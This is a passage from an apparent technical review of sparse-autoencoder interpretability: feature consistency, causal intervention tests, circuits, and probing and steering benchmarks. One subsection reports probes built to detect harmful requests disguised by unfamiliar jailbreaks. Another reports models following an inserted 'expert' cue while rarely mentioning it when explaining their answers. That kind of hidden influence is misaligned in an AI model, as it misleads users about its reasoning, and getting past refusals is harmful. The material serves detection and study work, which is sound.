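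This defence replaces the claim that individual latents are the model's units with a claim about groups of latents. To test that claim, researchers would have to check whether the same groups or subspaces reappear across training runs.

Unstable latents also matter less to the model on average. Removing a set of stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But unstable latents fire less than half as often, and averages over tokens are a poor measure of rare features, so some unstable latents could still be important. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

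### Consistency as a benchmark

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think that this pessimism has gone too far. They argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing:

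PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|,

where n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and a′ⱼ are the decoder directions of each matched pair. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, so it doesn't show what fraction of latents the runs shared. The average would be the same if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% had a cosine of 0.45. It is also a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The rarest latents averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average similarity along with the fraction of latents with any match above 0.7 and the fraction that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

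Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why separate runs could find the same features. Two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents, if three conditions hold: no two different combinations of k latents can produce the same activation, reconstruction is perfect, and the data cover enough combinations. The example in which (5, 4) was the sum of two different pairs of directions breaks the first condition.

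The theorem assumes k × C(n, k)² training examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. No real SAE is trained on that much data or reconstructs its inputs perfectly, so the theorem can't guarantee that dictionaries from separate runs will agree, though they might agree with far less data.

One of their artificial experiments shows that disagreement between runs doesn't always mean failure. They gave SAEs 160 latents to learn 80 true features. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but separate runs had a PW-MCC of only 0.77. With latents to spare, each run could represent the same features in somewhat different ways. Agreement is therefore necessary for the claim that a dictionary lists all of the model's features and nothing else, but not for the weaker claim that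 the dictionary contains those features somewhere. With a language model, though, nobody could tell which latents were spare.

Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and describe any dictionary as one of several valid approximations.

### Agreement from a shared cause

Even high agreement between runs would not show that the latents match the model's own features. Two runs may agree because both found those features, or because something else led them to the same latents. For example, a method that ignored the model and always returned the same list of directions would have perfect agreement across runs.

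Separate runs usually share their training data, design and loss, so any bias in these affects every run. If combining "blue" and "square" lowers the loss, training favors combining them in every run. The same is true of absorption. Leask and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Yet they also found these dictionaries to be incomplete and, in at least one case, made of divisible latents.

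Small details of training can make features from separate runs match more closely. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order the same across runs, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its original *Gemma Scope* release started from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers could match latents between SAEs for adjacent layers.

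Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs have less in common. If SAEs with different designs, sizes and training texts all learned the same latent, the latent would be less likely to come from a quirk of one loss or dataset. All of them would still rely on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, so they could learn the same wrong units if that assumption is false.

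## Does changing a latent and seeing an effect show that the model uses it?

Even perfect agreement between training runs would leave open what the model does with a latent. To find out, researchers edit the latent while the model runs and watch the output. Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "plural subject" that fires on "teachers" in "The teachers". Editing it could support any of three statements:

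- Effect: editing the latent changes the model's output.
- Specific effect: the edit changes the output as the label predicts, here by shifting probability from "are" to "is", and changes little else.
- Ordinary use: when nobody intervenes, the model chooses "are" because of what this latent measures.

All three belong on the intervention rung of the ladder of causation, but they need different experiments.

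| Statement | Intervention that tests it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Zero or amplify the latent, and compare with an equally large edit in another direction | Whether the effect has anything to do with the label |
| Specific effect | Swap in the latent's value from another input, and measure both the intended change and the side effects | Whether the edit works by a route the model normally uses |
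| Ordinary use | Keep to values that real inputs produce, check that the behaviour disappears without the latent, and trace the effect through the layers in between | Whether the latent is the model's own unit or only overlaps with it |

### RAVEL

RAVEL, one of the eight evaluations in *SAEBench*, tests for a specific effect. Karvonen and colleagues use prompts about cities and Nobel Prize winners that the language model completes correctly. In their example, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. The procedure has three steps:

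1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and on "Tokyo is a city", and encode the activation at each city's last token with the SAE.
2. Replace some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo. A mask, with one on/off entry per latent, determines which ones.
3. Decode the mixture, put it back into the model, and let the model complete the prompt.

The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes as intended, from France to Japan. The isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. RAVEL averages the two.

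The score averages cause and isolation, so a useless edit still gets about 0.5. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation, and one that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets the reverse. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method that learns its own directions from the labels, and it scored 0.87. An SAE's score is therefore best judged on a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.87 rather than 0 to 1.

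A good score may partly result from training the mask. Karvonen and colleagues train it on 7,000 labelled examples, half for making the intended change and half for leaving other facts alone, which are the two things the score measures. With a dictionary of 65,000 latents, the mask has 65,000 entries to adjust, so training could find a group of latents that jointly changes the country even if none of them means "country". Testing on 3,000 further examples helps rule out a mask that merely memorised its training prompts, but it doesn't show that the SAE had separated country from language before the mask was trained. The original version of RAVEL chose latents with a linear classifier, which at least didn't optimise the choice for the final score.

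Researchers can separate the mask's contribution from the dictionary's by training the same kind of mask on a dictionary that has learned little or nothing, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does with frozen dictionaries.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

The score of 0.87 shows that the edits are possible at that layer. Without it, a low score could mean either that the SAE is poor or that the edits can't be made there.

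A supervised dictionary, which researchers build from labels, provides the same kind of yardstick for a single task. In the indirect-object task, the two-name task described earlier, researchers could average the activations over all sentences whose answer is "Mary" and subtract the overall average to get a direction for "Mary". Doing the same for "Anna" gives a second direction. Subtracting the first and adding the second should then change the answer from Mary to Anna. With an SAE, a researcher has to get the same result by switching a few latents off and others on.

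Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, compared edits made with several SAE designs to edits made with a supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionary in edit quality, and TopK and gated SAEs generally did better than the other variants. Earlier work using the same comparison found much weaker results for SAEs, but it had not tried to optimize each design.

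This is good evidence for a specific effect, because the SAEs learned without labels and still came close to directions computed from labels. But it covers one narrow task, and Makelov used a heuristic to pick SAEs that were good for editing, so a typical SAE may do worse. Karvonen and colleagues add that the method is hard to extend because building a supervised dictionary takes detailed knowledge of the task.

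### SCR and TPP

Editing a few strong latents can change an answer even when many other latents carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added two tests that set latents to zero. Doing so removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), automates a method called SHIFT from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It works as follows:

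1. Collect biographies of male professors and female nurses only, and train a linear classifier on the language model's activations to tell the professions apart. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these texts, so the classifier learns to use both.
2. Train another classifier to detect gender, and find the latents that contribute most to it. The main results use 20 latents.
3. Zero those latents, and test the profession classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

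The score is the share of the possible improvement that the zeroing achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained only on profession − accuracy before).

In Marks and colleagues' original experiment, a person chose the latents they judged irrelevant to profession. Zeroing these latents raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained without the bias. On the SCR scale that is 26.6 / 31.1, or 0.86. Zeroing neurons instead raised accuracy only to 75.5%, or 0.44 on the same scale, so the latents isolated gender much better than neurons did.

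Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets with several classes, such as five professions. Karvonen and colleagues train one classifier per class, zero the latents that contribute most to one of them, and retest them all:

TPP = average fall in accuracy for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes.

Suppose zeroing the "dentist" latents cuts the dentist classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the others' by 3 points on average. The difference is 22 points. (The formula as Karvonen and colleagues print it has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but they treat higher scores as better.)

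SCR and TPP both intervene on latents, but neither measures the language model's output. Their classifiers are linear, so each computes w · x + b from an activation x. Zeroing a latent that fires with strength z and has decoder direction d changes the classifier's output by −z(w · d). This change depends on the SAE and the classifier, but not on what the model's later layers do with x. Karvonen and colleagues consider this an advantage because they can reuse stored activations. After setup, TPP takes about 2 minutes per SAE and SCR about 6, compared with 45 for RAVEL.

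A latent can do well on SCR and TPP even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a latent at layer 12 encodes gender, but no later layer uses it. Zeroing it would improve the profession classifier and raise the SCR score, but the model would still produce exactly the same text. A high SCR or TPP score shows that a small group of latents holds most of the information a linear classifier can use about one concept, and little about others. If the scores are reliable, this is evidence about how well the dictionary separates concepts, but not about whether the model uses those latents.

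### Circuits built from latents

Marks and colleagues also tested latents inside the model, on the task of matching a verb to its subject. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε,

where ε is the reconstruction error. The equation holds for any dictionary, good or bad, because ε is defined as whatever the reconstruction misses. It allowed them to treat every latent and every error vector as a node in the model's computation.

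To find the nodes that matter, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the model's preference between two verbs:

m = log P("are") − log P("is").

A node's indirect effect is how much m changes on one input when the node is set to its value on the other. For example, if m is −3 for "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one latent is set to its value on "The teachers", that latent's indirect effect is 2. Patching every node separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and kept the nodes whose estimated effects were above a threshold. These nodes and the connections between them form a circuit.

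They then set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average. If the full model's preference for the right verb is 4, the averaged model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness asks whether the circuit has missed anything. It is the same score for all the nodes outside the circuit, and it should be near 0, since the rest of the model should not be able to do the task alone.

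Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because some of the nodes are error vectors, each of which contains 512 uninterpreted numbers in Pythia-70M. The errors make up only 1–15% of the variance, yet removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing them from the attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the effects differently, reports the same pattern. A high faithfulness score with the error nodes included therefore doesn't show that the latents alone can produce the behaviour.

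The completeness results are better evidence that the model normally uses the latents. Setting only a few of the circuit's nodes to their averages eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with every error vector left in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. The errors evidently could not make up for the missing latents, so the model's normal choice of verb depends on something those latents carry. The latents may still not be the model's own units, because removing a direction that merely overlaps with the model's representation of grammatical number would also do damage. The score covers only this task, so it doesn't measure whether the model lost other abilities.

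The circuits that people study by hand are smaller and explain less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues inspected a circuit of 86 nodes. It suggests a sensible procedure, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries that information past the intervening clause and promotes the matching verb form. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

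### How well replacement models agree with the original

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model at once, leaving the attention layers unchanged. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones.

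With 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. But when the next token isn't obvious, the replacement model often predicts a different one.

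To explain a particular prompt, they therefore use a local replacement model, which adds back the reconstruction errors and holds the attention patterns at their original values. Its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, but the construction guarantees this even with a bad transcoder. Their attribution graphs, which show how latents contribute to one another and to the output, describe this local model. Experiments are needed to test whether they also describe the original.

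| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token, full replacement model and original | Same on 50% of selected prompts |
| Share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens and not from error terms, in one example graph | 61%, or 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer |
| Influence of one latent on another according to the graph, and the measured effect of removing the first | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
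| Effects of the same edit in the local model and the original, one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

The disagreement in the last row grows considerably over further layers. So a graph is a reasonable guide to which latents affect each other directly, but a long chain of steps needs to be tested separately.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests in several case studies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. If the 6 likewise replaced a missing 9, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking this kind of explanation "with a grain of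 salt".

These edits are better evidence of a specific effect than of ordinary use. "Suppressing" here means setting each latent to minus its original value, and a latent is never negative when the model runs normally. In another case study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers where editing each group of latents reduced the output most, which shows how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

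A transcoder can also reproduce every output of a network while computing it through different steps. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, each true when exactly one of its inputs is true, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the real network's answer, which someone looking only at the transcoder would not predict.

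The post attributes this to the sparsity penalty. Once a latent is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another latent in a later layer adds much more. The evidence from real models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones, while transcoders trained separately for each layer showed no such imbalance. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen, their per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers, a process that the cross-layer version leaves out.

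### Patches that work through a dormant route

An edit can also succeed without changing the variable the model uses if it works through the hidden pathways described earlier, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant. These pathways depend on directions that don't affect later layers, and feed-forward blocks have many of them. In GPT-2 Small, each block turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values can't affect the block's output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced one block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that changed the model's answers, and its effect was stronger than before. Random weights contain no information about the task, so a successful patch in that block can't show where the model stores the relevant variable.

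Their trained direction in the feed-forward block lost most of its effect without the part that can't affect later layers, but one in the residual stream did not. Patching along the residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the right name, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong one. Without the part that can't affect the relevant attention heads, it still removed 127.5%, and patching the whole activation removed 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely in the residual stream because everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through it and so can't bypass the patch.

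Wu and colleagues use the toy network to argue that some directions Makelov and colleagues accept also fail this test, which drops the unreadable part of a direction. The network's hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Changing the hidden values by (0, −0.4, 0.8) does not affect the output, and subtracting this unreadable part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues use this remainder to patch the run on 1 with values from the run on 5, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5.

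That result depends on the length of the remainder. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. After the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the patch loses none of its effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it makes it smaller.

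Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) now passes too. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and every patch reduces to that direction once the unreadable part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. A real block has 768 outputs, so the test has more to distinguish.

The other main objection concerns the size of the effect in GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. They point out that if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but changes nothing that matters. But GPT-2 starts from odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name,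 and the patch would lower them to about 6 to 1 in a typical case. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found a direction that changed 70% of answers as intended in the residual stream but only 4% in the feed-forward block. The two groups disagree about what a partial success in the block means.

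Editing an SAE's latents is most likely to activate a dormant pathway when the edit is selected by its effect on the output, as with RAVEL's mask. Standard SAE training only reconstructs activations, so it doesn't favor dormant pathways. The SAEs in *SAEBench* also work on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found the problem less likely.

### Confidence intervals and null directions

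Two papers from 2026 propose stricter standards for interventions in general. Neither tested SAE latents, but both apply to the scores above.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with sampling error. Researchers usually report an intervention's effect as a single number, even if they checked the results along the way and stopped when they looked convincing. Asiaee asks them to state which inputs and which edits the number averages over, and then to give an interval. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, the average is within

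√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 edits and 95% confidence, a score of 0.80 means 0.76 to 0.84. If the researcher wants to be free to look at any time and stop, the simplest valid interval is roughly 0.71 to 0.89. A more refined method reached the same certainty with 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments, which used digit classifiers and GPT-2 Small.

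Stating the edits matters because different edits test different claims. An explanation may hold when each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped but fail when the chance is 50%. The intervals cover only the average effect, so they don't show whether a patch works through a pathway that is normally inactive.

An effect can also be real without having anything to do with the variable in question, and a suitable control addresses this problem. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers, so Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

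In the most promising case, a fitted direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry, which many researchers would accept as confirmation that the model uses the direction. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled cue labels. The resulting direction could not represent the cue, but it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure and the place of the intervention, which the comparison with a random direction had not shown.

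Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how much each edit changes the activations, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control edits differed in size, which could explain the result. The same check matters for latents, since zeroing one that fires strongly changes the activation far more than zeroing one that barely fires. A model that fails such a control may still use the variable through a route that nobody tested.

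## Does success or failure on a practical task show whether the method works?

A latent can pass every causal test and still not be useful if a simpler tool does the same job, so its usefulness has to be judged against the alternatives. Suppose a classifier built on SAE latents catches 95% of harmful requests, while an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations catches 98%. Using the SAE then gives a worse result and adds the cost of training it.

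Whether an SAE appears to succeed also depends on what it is compared with. *SAEBench*'s k-sparse probing compares SAE latents with the same number of entries from the raw activation, but anyone who just wanted a good classifier would use the whole activation.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this harder comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in k-sparse probing. The baseline probes were trained on the raw activations with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe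 ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes come first by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks whichever does best on validation data and then applies it to new test data. The SAE gets credit only for what it adds to the quiver:

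value added = test AUC when picking from all methods − test AUC when picking from the non-SAE methods.

Adding an SAE probe to the available methods can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. A practitioner choosing by validation score picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test data. In a blog post about their project, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs at first seemed to win on some noisy datasets because they were comparing the best test scores. The apparent wins proved unreliable once they chose by validation score.

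With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do poorly here because a reconstruction loses some information. They hoped SAEs would do better in harder conditions, where a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
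|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, such as another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data do not represent the test data well, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

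They also investigated why SAE probes performed poorly under covariate shift. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but the test sentences were in a different language. One of the probe's eight latents fired on mentions of living rooms, but another fired on objects related to scientific experiments. They asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and kept only the top one, which raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. They concluded that a third task needed all eight latents. Irrelevant latents therefore explain some of the failures, and reading the latents' descriptions can help remove them.

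One early success for SAE probes came partly from an unequal comparison. Using each latent's highest activation across the whole text, instead of its activation on the last token, raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baseline probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and Engels added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

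### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests for harmful help, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Both sets included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a harmful request followed by an instruction that made it harmless.

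A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, whereas Smith and colleagues had predicted they would lose less. Training the SAEs further on chat data reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

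Some of the loss comes from the reconstruction itself. A full linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than a probe on raw activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE evidently discards information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or about equal, but hardly that they were better. Smith and colleagues would have counted a score close to the linear probe's as a good sign, provided that the SAE probe worked differently.

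The comparison also understates what the SAEs contributed. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

It is hard to tell from a failure like this whether the SAE is at fault. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. Or the feature may exist and the SAE may have missed it. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They still lowered the priority of SAE research, citing their own experiment, other negative results, and the shortage of convincing successes.

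### SHIFT and the word-deletion baseline

SHIFT, the method behind *SAEBench*'s SCR test, appeared to succeed on a practical task. Marks and colleagues kept the latents irrelevant to profession at zero while retraining their classifier of professors and nurses on the same biased biographies. The retrained classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data.

In one control, zeroing the same number of random latents did nothing. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by how closely its activations match a list of named concepts, reached 83.3% on Pythia-70M and 90.2% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 93.1% and 95.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

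But they didn't try simply deleting the gendered words. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports the effect of removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. The table gives results for Pythia-70M on balanced test data. The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst.

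| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Word deletion, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Word deletion, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT's classifier used activations from layer 4, where word deletion does clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining. Moving the classifier to layer 1 removes the difference. A researcher with only the biased biographies might not know that layer 1 would generalise better, so the comparison slightly favours word deletion. Even so, someone who already knows that gender is the problem can get an equally good classifier without an SAE.

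The post also helps explain why deletion works. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues zeroed, 10 belong to an SAE trained on the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before any layer processes them. Zeroing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for zeroing only the other 45. Much of SHIFT's effect therefore came from latents for particular words.

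The post concludes that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would use an unwanted cue that no short list of words captures. SHIFT also has an advantage that this task doesn't measure. A person reading through the latents might notice a cue nobody suspected, whereas word deletion requires knowing which words to delete.

### Steering and detection on AxBench

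*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a wide range of other methods on two tasks. In concept detection, the task is to determine whether a passage contains a given concept. In steering, the task is to make a model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. Wu and colleagues steered with SAEs by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations.

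AxBench uses sets of 500 concepts taken from the automatically written descriptions of latents in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples for the methods it compares with SAEs.

A judge model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

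steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how strict this is. A model steered with a "China" latent was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0, although the plain average is 1. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly. It got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

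The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of added parameters. The full fine-tuning results cover only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.676 |
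| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs steered models far less well than prompting and fine-tuning did. Linear probes steered even worse than SAEs, although they were among the best methods for detecting concepts. Evidently, a direction that works well for detecting a concept does not always work well for making the model produce it.

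The last two rows use the same dictionaries. In one, Wu and colleagues matched each concept to the latent whose description supplied it. In the other, they chose the latent that best separated the training examples, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the failure at detection therefore came from matching concepts to the wrong latents rather than from a lack of suitable ones. The same change didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

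### A rebuttal with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would also improve steering. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fires and how well that share predicts each tag. They discarded rare tags and any latent that did little to promote related words in the model's output when amplified, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They scored these pairs with the AxBench method, choosing a steering strength for each one.

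On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on that model. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly chosen latents with their original descriptions, which scored about as low as sparse autoencoders did in *AxBench*.

Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to act on than a long automatic description. On the concept score alone, the gap between prompting and the latents mostly closed, which suggests that steered models lose points mainly on fluency and instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

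A low steering score can come from wrong labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every latent in a dictionary would score 0.6 if labelled correctly, but only a quarter of the labels are correct. If the mislabelled latents all score 0, the average is 0.15, close to the 0.165 in *AxBench*. The dictionary would be excellent, but anyone relying on its labels would get poor results. The *AxBench* result is good evidence against steering with automatically labelled latents, but much weaker evidence against the dictionaries.

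The rebuttal also tests something somewhat different from *AxBench*, which starts with a concept and requires a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the latents and all the tags and kept the best matches. Their result shows that the dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever concept a user wants. Part of the improvement also came from picking better latents rather than from better labels, since the latents they chose steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions.

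Their procedure also needs thousands of posts that people have already labelled. The fine-tuned models it was compared with learned from labelled examples too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they need no labels, and someone with labels could use them for fine-tuning instead. The method may not carry over to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public SAEs they tried.

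### Do interpretability scores predict steering?

If good descriptions matter so much, SAEs with higher interpretability scores might steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with *SAEBench*'s automated score and steering with the AxBench method, using 100 latents from each SAE.

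They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

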